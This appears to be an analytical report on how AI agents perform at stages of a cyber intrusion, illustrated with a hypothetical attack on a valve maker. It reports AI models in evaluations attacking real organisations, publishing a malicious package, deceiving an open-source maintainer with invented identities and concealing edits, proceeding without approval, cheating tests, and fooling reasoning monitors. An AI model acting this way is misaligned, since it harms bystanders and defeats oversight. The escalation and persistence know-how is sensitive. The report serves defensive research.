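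ARTEMIS has a component that checks whether each finding is relevant and reproducible before submitting it. This may reduce false reports, but it can miss a false finding that is reproducible, such as one based on a misleading response code that the server returns every time. Five of the eleven reports submitted with GPT-5 were false, compared with two of eleven with the mix of models, though chance could explain a difference that small.

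The trial gave participants full credit for a flaw if they exploited it and showed its effect, and less if they only confirmed that the conditions for it were present. It did not deduct points for false reports, which helps explain how ARTEMIS could come second with 82% of its reports valid. False reports would do more harm to an intruder, because later steps depend on earlier findings. If a plan relies on three findings, each as dependable as a report from ARTEMIS's better version, all three are real about 55% of the time. For the GPT-5 version, the figure is about one in six.

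Validation is especially hard when most of the candidates are false, as they were in the group's survey of Tarn. Suppose 4 of the 24 apparent vulnerabilities are real. An agent that confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones will list 3.6 real flaws and 4 false ones on average, so more than half of its list will be wrong. If the agent gets no better at recognising real flaws but confirms only 2% of the false ones, 90% of its list will be right.

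A test with a clear answer lowers that rate of false acceptance. Wiz and Irregular found that without a flag to confirm success, agents reported more false findings, exaggerated the importance of minor ones and had trouble telling meaningful access from noise. The flag also kept agents working after partial progress, when they might otherwise have stopped. An intruder can test some of its claims just as clearly. It can try a password on the account, or check that a program runs commands on another machine by having it return something that only that machine contains.

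Even a clear test confirms only what it measures. One agent in the Wiz and Irregular study gave up on its website, explored its own test environment and found a database that the testers had left reachable by mistake. The database contained the flag, so the agent passed without attacking the website. In a July 2026 post, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An intruder at Tarn could use any route to the drawings, but a successful log-in would not prove that a machine was worth having, since defenders sometimes set up decoys for intruders to break into.

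In the 2025 spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed, human operators did much of this checking because the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist, as Irregular notes. Newer models can more often prove their findings themselves. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities during testing, some of them in widely used software. A working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but it gives no evidence that the machine belongs to the right company.

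### Attacks on the wrong companies

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a further search and disclosed it in a later assessment. In every case, the model's task was to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access but had set no limits on where it could look. The internet was available because of a mistake in the set-up of the test environment, which an outside partner had built.

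Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, a company whose name happened to match a real web address. It found the real company online and attacked it in four runs, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on. It assumed the company was a permitted target because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

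Instructions in the fictional company's files mentioned a software package that did not exist, so Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The model expected the fictional company to install the package, but fifteen real systems ran it instead during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the firm's infrastructure.

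Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the authorities that certified its connections and because the systems showed the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. When automated scanners began to install the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise too.

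The third model, an internal research model, could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It had spent considerable time testing whether the internet was real and had concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It later found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

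*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar case in tests that Irregular ran. An OpenAI model was told to attack a fictional target and was falsely told that it had no internet access. The target's name matched a real domain, and the model exploited the website there, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular has also reported related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same test environment.

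The Claude models in the July disclosure broke in easily, using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The attacks could not complete the task, because no real company held the flag. Each run took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. These attacks are strong evidence that a model can carry out the technical steps successfully and still misidentify its target.

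The false statement about internet access made these errors more likely, and a criminal would have little reason to mislead an agent in that way. But even without a false instruction, the eleven servers of the sold heating division would be enough to lead an agent at Tarn into the same mistake.

### Forbidden routes to the right target

AISI's tests that month went wrong in a different way. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models attempted a challenge on two cyber ranges. AISI had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had not specified what agents could do on the internet or told them not to manipulate people.

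AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The 19 actions were not all independent, because most belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target gets from someone else. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

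The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol also involved real accounts and services outside the range. OpenAI says the model was looking for a way into the simulated network. It had therefore identified the target correctly and gone through third parties to reach it, so a better check of the target's identity would not have prevented either action.

The test was partly to blame, because AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, leading agents to believe wrongly that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had the right instructions. The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they tried to deceive them. AISI is unsure when the agents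 understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

Supply-chain attacks also occurred in later AISI simulations. In a post on 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

This seems to conflict with the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published account of the model's testing, which describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI's simulations presumably did.

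### Mistaken identity or disregard of limits

Better models should make fewer identification errors, because they can gather more evidence and interpret it better. They will not necessarily respect limits more than earlier models did. How much they will help therefore depends on whether identification errors or a failure to respect limits caused these cases.

Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief is driving an agent's attack by correcting the belief and seeing whether the agent stops. Anthropic did this by restarting its models at chosen points in the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main error was therefore misjudging what the exercise permitted, though it was also reckless to attack a company it knew to be real without checking first.

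Mythos 5 reacted differently. As the signs that the internet was real became clearer, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its first decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgement.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. It has since revised that view, partly because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify an action.

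An experiment with Mythos 5 shows how biased reasoning makes it hard to tell a mistake from disregard. Anthropic gave separate copies of the model individual outputs from the original run, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently during a task it had reason to continue, so more skill at reading evidence might not fix the problem. An AI checker that relies on the agent's own account may also miss the error. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed this attack because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated.

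GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to explain as a mistake. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites outside evaluations, described in the system card, in which the model sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a person's approval. An agent that asks has presumably recognised that it may need permission. But the model could also have recognised that it was in a simulation, and OpenAI warns that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

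Training may reduce both problems. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in its training explain the drop, but it has found no single cause of the biased reasoning. Before doing harm, the newer models always stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would act on a real network.

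Clear instructions about scope also help. In the university trial, the participants knew which networks they could test, and Lin and colleagues saw no agent go outside those networks. However, those agents ran on older models, and a researcher watched them throughout. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope.

An agent that ignores limits is not much of a bottleneck for a criminal, who has no authorised scope to exceed. It mainly endangers bystanders, although harassing them may also draw attention to the operation. If the agent mistakes another system for the target, however, the criminal doesn't get the drawings. A security tester can guard against such mistakes with conventional software that blocks every address outside the list agreed with the client. The group attacking Tarn could do the same, but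 would first have to work out which of the 60 machines belonged on the list.

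## Privilege escalation: from one machine to control of a network

Even after confirming that a server belongs to Tarn Valves, the group still lacks the access rights to open what is on it. Agents can now gain extra rights on a single machine very reliably, but gaining them across a network has proved harder.

On a single machine, escalation means going from an ordinary user to the administrator, called root on Linux, who can read and change everything there. The causes fall into three classes. A misconfiguration gives ordinary users a power they should not have, such as being able to alter a program that the administrator runs. A reused credential gives access to more than its owner intended. An unpatched flaw is a known software error that nobody has fixed on that machine.

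Across a network, rights belong to accounts, and the machines enforce them. Most large companies manage their accounts with Active Directory, a Microsoft product that records which account may use which machine, folder or program. They can divide it into domains, each with its own accounts and administrators. The same three classes of cause apply, but the intruder has to trace rights from one account to the next. At Tarn, the salesperson's account leads to the technician's because the technician left a credential on the sales server. Someone who inspected each machine separately might find nothing alarming, because the danger comes from the combination.

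### Practice on single machines

Escalation on one machine is probably the best-automated part of an intrusion, because the agent can see most of the problem and can tell when it has solved it. The relevant files, settings and running programs are all on that machine, and the agent has succeeded if it can read something that only the administrator can read. Developers can therefore check results automatically and repeat the task on identical copies of the machine as often as they like.

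Conventional tools had long automated the inspection but mostly left people to interpret the results and carry out the attack. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) points out that such tools follow fixed rules, so they would miss a password mentioned in a stored email. The researchers built a set of Linux machines, each with one planted weakness, and had language models attack them. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded against 33% of the machines unaided, 66% when it also reflected on its results to keep track of its progress, and 83% when it got hints as well. Llama 3, which users can run on their own computers, never got above 33%.

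Hints help because finding the weakness is harder for these models than exploiting it. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) found that combining hints with better scaffolding raised the success rate of two small models from 8% to 67%, but that finding the weakness remained the main constraint.

Training has since removed much of that constraint, at least for familiar weaknesses. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Local LLM Agents for Linux Privilege Escalation with Verifiable Rewards*, started from Qwen3 4B, a model small enough for a consumer graphics card. They generated practice machines with ten kinds of weakness, varying the names, passwords and file locations so the model could not memorise them. The model first learned to imitate a larger model's successful attempts, then practised by trial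 and error, receiving a reward whenever an automatic check confirmed that it had become root.

Normann and colleagues tested the models on the twelve scenarios from the earlier Linux experiments, which they had excluded from training. All twelve are documented misconfigurations or careless uses of credentials, so the test does not cover unpatched flaws. Each model attempted each scenario ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the machine. The main measure was the share of attempts that reached root within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model.

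| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Cost of 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $2.69 |
| Qwen3 4B after both stages | 93.3% | $2.13 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $28.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model it imitated | 99.2% | $4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $175.90 |

An earlier version of the paper, with a differently trained model, reported 95.8%. Training the current model cost about $121, which its owner would recover in savings over Claude after roughly 700 successes. The small model was also quicker, succeeding in 78.3% of attempts within five rounds, compared with 66.7% for Claude.

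Normann and colleagues compare these figures with a human success rate of about 75%. That rate comes from the earlier experiments and from one professional with seven years' experience, who spent about five minutes on each scenario and could use the internet and any tools. The comparison is too loose to show that the small model is better than a person.

The trained model averaged 93.3% because it succeeded in every attempt on eleven scenarios but in only two of ten attempts on the twelfth. The twelfth involved containers, the separate compartments in which many servers run programs, and tested the only family of weakness that Normann and colleagues had deliberately withheld from training. In every failed attempt the model spotted the weakness, and it usually became administrator inside a container, but it did not gain control of the machine itself. Claude and Gemma solved the same scenario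 every time, so a larger model's broader knowledge can make up for the missing practice.

Training with easily checked rewards can teach a model the wrong lesson. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, the model often tried familiar attacks before it had seen any evidence that they would work. Its success rate on unseen practice machines peaked at 90% and fell to 75% as training continued, compared with a fall from 88% to 83% when the model was rewarded only for success. Wrong guesses do no harm on a disposable practice machine, but on a monitored network they could alert defenders.

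### Tracing rights across a network

In a network, by contrast, the agent sees only what its current accounts have access to, it may not know whether a step brought it closer to the goal, and nobody resets the network after a mistake.

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) was an early test of what agents could do under these conditions. It used Game of Active Directory, a practice network with five Windows servers in three domains and simulated users who generate background activity. The agent started with a machine already connected to the network, as testers do in an assumed-breach test, and had a list of likely usernames but no working account. OpenAI's o1 planned the operation and GPT-4o carried it out.

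The agent compromised between one and three accounts in each of the six two-hour runs. Across all the runs, it compromised five different accounts at an average cost of about $17 each. It left an average of 6.5 promising leads unpursued per run.

Some of the lost time went on faulty commands, which made up 36% of the total. In the easier cases, the tool rejected the command with an error message. In others, it accepted a meaningless value, and the resulting failure looked like a network fault. An agent that misreads such a failure may drop a good lead or spend an hour investigating a working server.

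The agent was worse at linking evidence from different places than at reading it. A script in the practice network's shared folders contained an employee's password, and the agent recognised the password whenever it examined the script. Another file was a message between two employees, and an ordinary word in it could have been a password. The agent picked out both names but did not connect them with the accounts it had already listed, and it never added the word to its guesses. Anyone who knew that both employees had accounts would probably have tried the word.

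A credential also has to match the domain and account on which the agent tries it. Suppose Tarn's two sites have separate domains, and each has an account called "maintenance" with a different password. An agent that records one site's password without its domain may discard it as wrong after it fails at the other site, or assume it is valid everywhere because it worked once. Agents in the Canadian study made a similar mistake when they kept trying one account's password on a different account.

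A successful log-in can also mislead an agent, because some servers admit unknown users as guests with almost no rights. A replication report on Happe and Cito's study, also titled *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026), includes a prompt instructing the agent to be extra careful with log-in results and guest accounts. Such a specific warning suggests that agents had been mistaking guest access for a working credential.

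An agent can also make mistakes that it cannot undo. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords. If Tarn's limit is five, eight agents that each guess the technician's password once will lock the account, and the technician will notice. Happe and Cito add that an attack on a software flaw can crash the server and close off other routes that depended on that server. An agent may also change a directory entry to give itself access, then be unable to restore the old value because it kept no record of it.

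Newer results on the same practice network are much better. Dos Santos (2026), in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, tested NeuroSploit, a scaffold with 22 specialised agents for Active Directory and seven prepared plans for long attack sequences. Starting from one low-privilege account and without human help, Claude Opus 4.8 used the scaffold to compromise all three domains in a median of 134 minutes over three runs. Three Claude Opus models with the same tools but no scaffold covered only 21% to 54% of the attack paths, compared with at least 96% for the models with it, and produced 3.2 times as many false findings.

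He attributes the weaker results to three mistakes. The models chose familiar attacks and overlooked others that were available. They lost track of the network's condition, guessing passwords so often that accounts locked or changing settings without recording the old ones. They also declared success when it seemed plausible, without confirming it from a tool's output. To prevent these mistakes, his scaffold chooses agents based on what it has found on the network, checks the network's account lockout rule before any password guessing, and requires a test log-in with a recovered password before the next step. The safeguards stopped some password guessing that would have locked accounts, so the models were still making that mistake.

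This is evidence that much of the difficulty lies in keeping and checking records, which conventional software does well. It is not strong evidence about an unfamiliar company's network, because Dos Santos tested his own tool, and its prepared plans cover the same kinds of weakness that the practice network contains. The improvement over Happe and Cito's agent is also not a fair measure of progress in the models, because that agent started without an account and had two hours per run, while NeuroSploit started with an account and had up to eight hours.

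### Success on the condition that a path exists

Every one of these experiments used machines that somebody had made breakable. The results therefore give the chance of success if there is a path to higher rights, and an intruder needs to know the chance of success on a machine that may not have one:

chance of success = chance that a path exists × chance of success if it does

If only 30% of the machines the group meets have an escalation path, a figure invented for illustration, the small model's success rate falls from 93.3% to 28% and Claude's falls from 100% to 30%. Using Claude, which is much more expensive, would gain the group only two percentage points, because nearly all the remaining failures come from machines that no model could break by these methods.

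A reliable agent does have another advantage, which is that its failures are informative. Suppose it has used 20 rounds on one of Tarn's machines without success. With the same invented 30%, the chance that a path exists and the agent missed it is:

(0.30 × 0.067) ÷ (0.30 × 0.067 + 0.70) ≈ 3%

The group could reasonably give up and try elsewhere. After a failure by the untrained model, the chance would still be 20%. It would be about 26% if the machine's only possible weakness was of the kind that the trained model solved in two of ten attempts. The group would not know in advance which case it was in.

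That calculation assumes that the agent reports its failures. Normann and colleagues did not measure whether their model stops or reports a nonexistent weakness when a machine has no path to higher privileges. They had also confirmed that every practice machine could be exploited, so training never rewarded the model for giving up.

An intruder with footholds on many machines can partly avoid the problem, but extra machines, like extra tries, help only if the attempts do not all fail for the same reason. Companies usually set up their laptops from a common template, so Tarn's laptops may all have the path or all lack it. Even control of a laptop may not give the intruder access to the file server.

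Network tests can overstate agents' abilities in the same way. Game of Active Directory contains many deliberate weaknesses, so an agent that misses one route can take another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that puzzle-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that performance on attacks with several stages remains limited. It also warns that recording only success or failure does not distinguish real ability from adaptation to a particular test. In one benchmark it covers, developers detected 71 cases of memorisation, and success fell by 29% after they removed the effect.

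Models may have memorised solutions to this practice network, because they are public. Happe and Cito searched their logs for signs of this, such as an agent using a password it had not yet discovered, and found none. Newer models may have seen more of the published solutions, so the same check is worth repeating on dos Santos's runs.

In AISI's Zero Energy range, two OpenAI models reached the objective in every completed run. This is strong evidence, and the best available, that agents can escalate through a network without a route planted by the test designer, although the flaws in the range's set-up may have made it easier than a well-run company's network.

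### What banned accounts used AI for

Anthropic's records suggest that criminals do not use agents heavily for escalation, despite how capable agents are in tests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarised each account's activity and matched it to the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations.

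Privilege escalation made up 2.4% of the observations and lateral movement 0.7%. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI for lateral movement, while 560 used it to develop malware and 84.4% used it for defence evasion, the ATT&CK tactic of avoiding detection. Attacks on Active Directory were also less common in the data than in real intrusions.

The small percentages exaggerate the gap, however. The average account has about 17 observations and the median account used 16 different techniques, so each technique seems to be counted once per account, however often the account used it. On that basis, a technique that every account used would make up only 6% of the total. Guru and colleagues report that 22.5% of accounts used AI for privilege escalation and impact (the stage where attackers do damage), a much larger share than 2.4%.

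The 2.4% also depends on how techniques are labelled. Attackers usually escalate across a network with stolen credentials, but ATT&CK files credential theft under a separate tactic. An attacker who escalated at Tarn by finding the technician's password might therefore not be counted in the 2.4%. Happe and Cito also used ATT&CK to sort their agent's tasks, and no privilege escalation technique was among the ten most common, even though the agent's whole purpose was to gain more rights.

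Even allowing for this, lateral movement is rare in the data, and there are several possible explanations.

Inability probably explains some of the concentration on the early stages of attacks. The period began only weeks after Happe and Cito published their results, when compromising three accounts in two hours was a good result for an agent. But the models improved a great deal over the following year, and Guru and colleagues found that the concentration stayed stable. There are also clear exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, the AI system in the GTG-1002 campaign carried out both privilege escalation and lateral movement itself. In a criminal case, an intruder went from one stolen token, a digital pass that proves an identity, to full control of a cloud system in about three hours.

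Safeguards are a weaker explanation. Claude may have refused some requests for help inside a victim's network, but it should also have refused to write malware, which was among the most common uses. Safeguards would explain the pattern only if they were considerably stricter about live intrusions than about malicious code. Guru and colleagues do not report how often Claude refused at each stage, so this cannot be tested with their data.

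It seems more likely that few of these people got far enough to need the help. Anyone can ask for malware, but lateral movement requires a foothold in somebody's network. If only 80 of the 832 accounts had ever obtained one (again an invented figure), the 54 that used AI for lateral movement would be two-thirds of those in a position to do so. Those who do get inside can also use conventional tools. Guru and colleagues' risk scores fit this explanation, since the 54 averaged 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. However, the score includes the model's contribution to the harm and the potential impact, so accounts that used AI inside a network would tend to score higher anyway.

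The choice of accounts could bias the figures in either direction. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to map, which may favour long and ambitious operations. But Anthropic may have banned some people while they were still preparing and had no network to move through. The data also include only people who used Claude, so someone who ran a small trained model on their own computer, as Normann and colleagues did, would not appear in them.

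## Access maintenance: staying inside over days and weeks

An intruder who can already open a file may still have to wait until it is worth taking. At Tarn Valves, the group has reached the engineering server, but the engineers need another five weeks to finish the drawings. A spy may need to stay inside indefinitely, because next month's email could matter as much as this month's.

In the earlier stages an agent makes progress by acting, but during the wait it mostly has to keep the access it has. Many events that could end that access are outside its control.

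### What the group has to keep

An intrusion run by a hosted AI model, one that a provider supplies over the internet, depends on five things.

| What has to last | What can end it | At Tarn Valves |
|---|---|---|
| The foothold | A restart, a replaced machine, or a defender who removes the intruder's software | Tarn installs its monthly updates |
| Valid credentials | A changed password, an expired session or a closed account | The technician changes jobs |
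| The channel to the operator | A blocked connection, or the loss of the server at the other end | The contractor blocks an address it doesn't recognise |
| The agent's record of the operation | A faulty summary, or a change in the network that the record misses | The agent forgets which folder will hold the drawings |
| The account that supplies the model | A ban, or a stolen key that its owner cancels | The provider closes the group's account in the third week |

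The contractor can attack the foothold, the credentials and the channel. The record and the model account are on the attackers' side, and both cause much less trouble for a team of people working by hand.

The record can lose details because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. McFadyen and colleagues note that long runs of AISI's 32-step attack rely on compaction, in which the scaffold shortens the earlier part of the record to make room. A shortened record might keep the technician's password but omit which site it works on.

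Even a complete record goes out of date. Tarn may replace a server or move the drawings during the five weeks, so in the fifth week the agent has to recheck what it validated in the first.

Attackers already keep records of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, labelled GTG-10007, that saved its target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions. Each new session could then resume a campaign midway.

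### How long access lasts

If defenders have the same chance *h* of detecting the intruder every day, and detection ends the access, then the access lasts at least *T* days with probability (1 − *h*)ᵀ. At 3% a day, 40% of intrusions last at least 30 days, and 34% last the five weeks that the group at Tarn needs. The formula has the same form as the one for a chain of steps. A more skilled agent can shorten a chain, but it can't shorten the wait at Tarn, which depends on how fast Tarn's engineers draw.

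A rough value for *h* comes from dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before discovery. If *m* is the median dwell time, half the intruders remain undiscovered after *m* days, so (1 − *h*)ᵐ = ½ and *h* = 1 − 2^(−1/*m*).

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports the medians from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours on them in 2025. The formula turns them into these daily chances:

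| Mandiant's cases | Median dwell time | Daily chance of detection | Chance of lasting five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, previous year | 11 days | 6.1% | 11% |
| All cases, 2025 | 14 days | 4.8% | 18% |
| Espionage, 2025 | 122 days | 0.6% | 82% |

The last two rows differ too much for a single value of *h* to describe intruders in general. If *h* were 4.8% a day, only about one intrusion in 400 million would last 400 days, yet Kutscher reports dwell times of nearly 400 days for one kind of malicious software. The intruders using it hid on network equipment that security software usually doesn't monitor.

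The overall median therefore depends heavily on which cases Mandiant handles. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to handling more intrusions that were long and stealthy. The rise doesn't mean that defenders became slower at finding any given intruder, and the share of organisations that first detected the intrusion themselves, rather than being told about it, rose from 43% to 52%.

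Data on discovered intrusions also leave out intruders who were never found. Suppose the true chance of detection is 1% a day and every intruder leaves after 30 days. Defenders would catch only 26% of them. Their median dwell time would be 14 days, the same as Mandiant's figure. The formula would then put the chance of detection at 4.8% a day, almost five times the true figure.

The real chance of detecting a quiet intruder is probably below 4.8% a day, for two further reasons. First, a ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands money, so its dwell time reflects how long it wanted to stay as well as how well it hid. Second, many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, which can make it impossible to establish when a long intrusion began. These data do not measure AI agents, since Kutscher does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches.

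An intruder can also lose access without being detected. Suppose that each day the group has a 3% chance of being detected at Tarn, and ordinary maintenance has a 2% chance of destroying its only foothold. The maintenance risk lowers the group's chance of keeping access for five weeks from 34% to 17%. A second foothold raises the chance that at least one survives maintenance from 49% to 74%, but it also gives the contractor something else to find. If it increases the daily chance of detection to 4%, the group's overall chance is 18%, compared with 17% with one foothold.

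### Speed and noise

A fast agent can sometimes finish and leave before it has to maintain access for long. Anthropic reports that criminals using Claude breached an enterprise software company and went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. Even if the chance of detection is 4.8% a day, an intruder who needs only one day has a 95% chance of finishing undetected.

Not all of this speed comes from AI. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another doing the damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. He attributes the fall to closer cooperation, in which the first group installs the second group's software during the break-in.

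Working faster can also make an intruder more visible, because it produces more unusual events per hour. Suppose a job would take a person 20 days, with a 3% chance of detection each day. The person would have a 54% chance of finishing undetected. An agent that does the job in two days has better odds only if its daily chance of detection is below 26%. If the risk depends on the actions taken rather than the days spent, and the agent takes the same actions as the person, working faster doesn't improve its odds.

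Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, tried to measure how often agents give themselves away. They ran eight models on 14 short tasks based on mistakes that agents had made in real security testing. A panel of three AI models then read each run and judged whether the agent had exposed the operation, for example by leaving identifiable traces or triggering alarms. Across 771 runs, the results were:

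- In 43.8%, the agent solved the task without exposing itself.
- In 24.5%, it solved the task but exposed itself.
- In the rest, it did not solve the task.

More than a third of the successes would therefore have left something for a defender to notice, and no model succeeded without exposing itself in more than 54% of its runs. GLM 5.2 solved the most tasks but exposed itself in 36% of its runs. Trinity Large exposed itself in only 6%, but it solved just 41% of its tasks.

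If a campaign consisted of five such tasks and the defenders noticed every exposure, an agent that completed all five would stay hidden 11% of the time. Real defenders miss many exposures, so the true figure should be higher. The test had no defender, and the three judges were also among the models tested. Dawson and Wood's prompt did not mention stealth, so an attacker who asked for it might get better results. However, in some of the real cases behind the tasks, agents had made these mistakes despite instructions to avoid them.

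At Tarn, speed helps only with the work before and after the wait. For most of the five weeks, an agent is safest doing very little. That may not suit a system whose scaffold prompts it for another action as soon as it finishes the last one.

### A spying operation that automated its upkeep

A suspected Russian espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, used AI for much of the work of maintaining access. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports that connect the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

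Anthropic observed two kinds of automated upkeep. In the first, AI agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's malicious software, and modified and rebuilt it when one did. The group had designed the agents to continue until no product they checked recognised the software.

The other kind concerned access to accounts. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage, both without human involvement. Ordinary software can run scheduled jobs, so AI may have contributed more to building this system than to operating it.

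People still directed the operation, stepping in mainly to refine the instructions for the automated work. Anthropic places the group among those in which a person made each targeting decision. In the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025, by contrast, the operators appear to have handed long-term access to other teams.

Anthropic goes further than these observations and argues that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. New detections used to slow attackers down, it argues, but capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round them faster than defenders can produce more. Anthropic gives no figures for how long a rebuild took, how often a rebuilt tool worked inside a victim's network, or how long the group kept its access anywhere. The case is good evidence that attackers can automate the cycle of detection and repair, but it doesn't establish whether they can do so faster than defenders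 can respond.

How much such a cycle helps depends on what was likely to expose the intruder. Suppose the 3% daily risk at Tarn consists of two percentage points from security products that recognise the group's software and one from the contractor noticing odd behaviour. If the agents removed the first risk completely, the chance of lasting five weeks would rise from 34% to 70%. But they would have to replace the software before Tarn's own security product recognised it, because an alarm would bring in the contractor, who might then look for everything else the group had left there. Rebuilding the software also wouldn't hide odd behaviour, such as a salesperson's account logging in at three in the morning.

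### Losing the model account

An attacker who relies on a hosted model can lose access to it even if no victim has detected the intrusion. The provider can see the agent's requests for every victim, so a ban can stop work against 20 organisations on the same day. The ban does not remove software already on their machines, but nothing will direct that software until the attacker finds another model.

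Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but the cases also show that attackers can replace lost access to a model, often with stolen API keys. These credentials let a program use a model at the owner's expense. Criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. A single hacktivist ran a month-long campaign in the spring of 2026 entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

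Stolen keys save the attacker money and make the activity look like the legitimate owner's. They also make access easier to maintain if the attacker has spares. If a key has a 5% daily chance of cancellation, it has only a 17% chance of lasting five weeks, but an attacker with spares can replace it within minutes. Spares help much less if the provider has learned to recognise the operation itself, because it can then block the same pattern of requests from any key. Anthropic says it built what it learned from these cases into its safeguards, but it does not report how long each operation had been running before the disruption.

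The constraint seems tighter for the strongest models. In these cases, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none on Fable or Mythos. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. Attackers can avoid the constraint by running an openly published model on their own machines, though these models are less capable than the best hosted ones.

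### Tests with an active defender

Most tests of autonomous intrusion provide little evidence about whether an agent can stay inside a network, because nobody tries to remove it. AISI describes the ranges it used in early 2026 as small, undefended networks to which the agent already has access. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Claude Mythos Preview faced security monitoring on those ranges.

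In April 2026, AISI said it would move to ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response. Zero Energy, a range it used later that year, still had nobody responding to the intruder.

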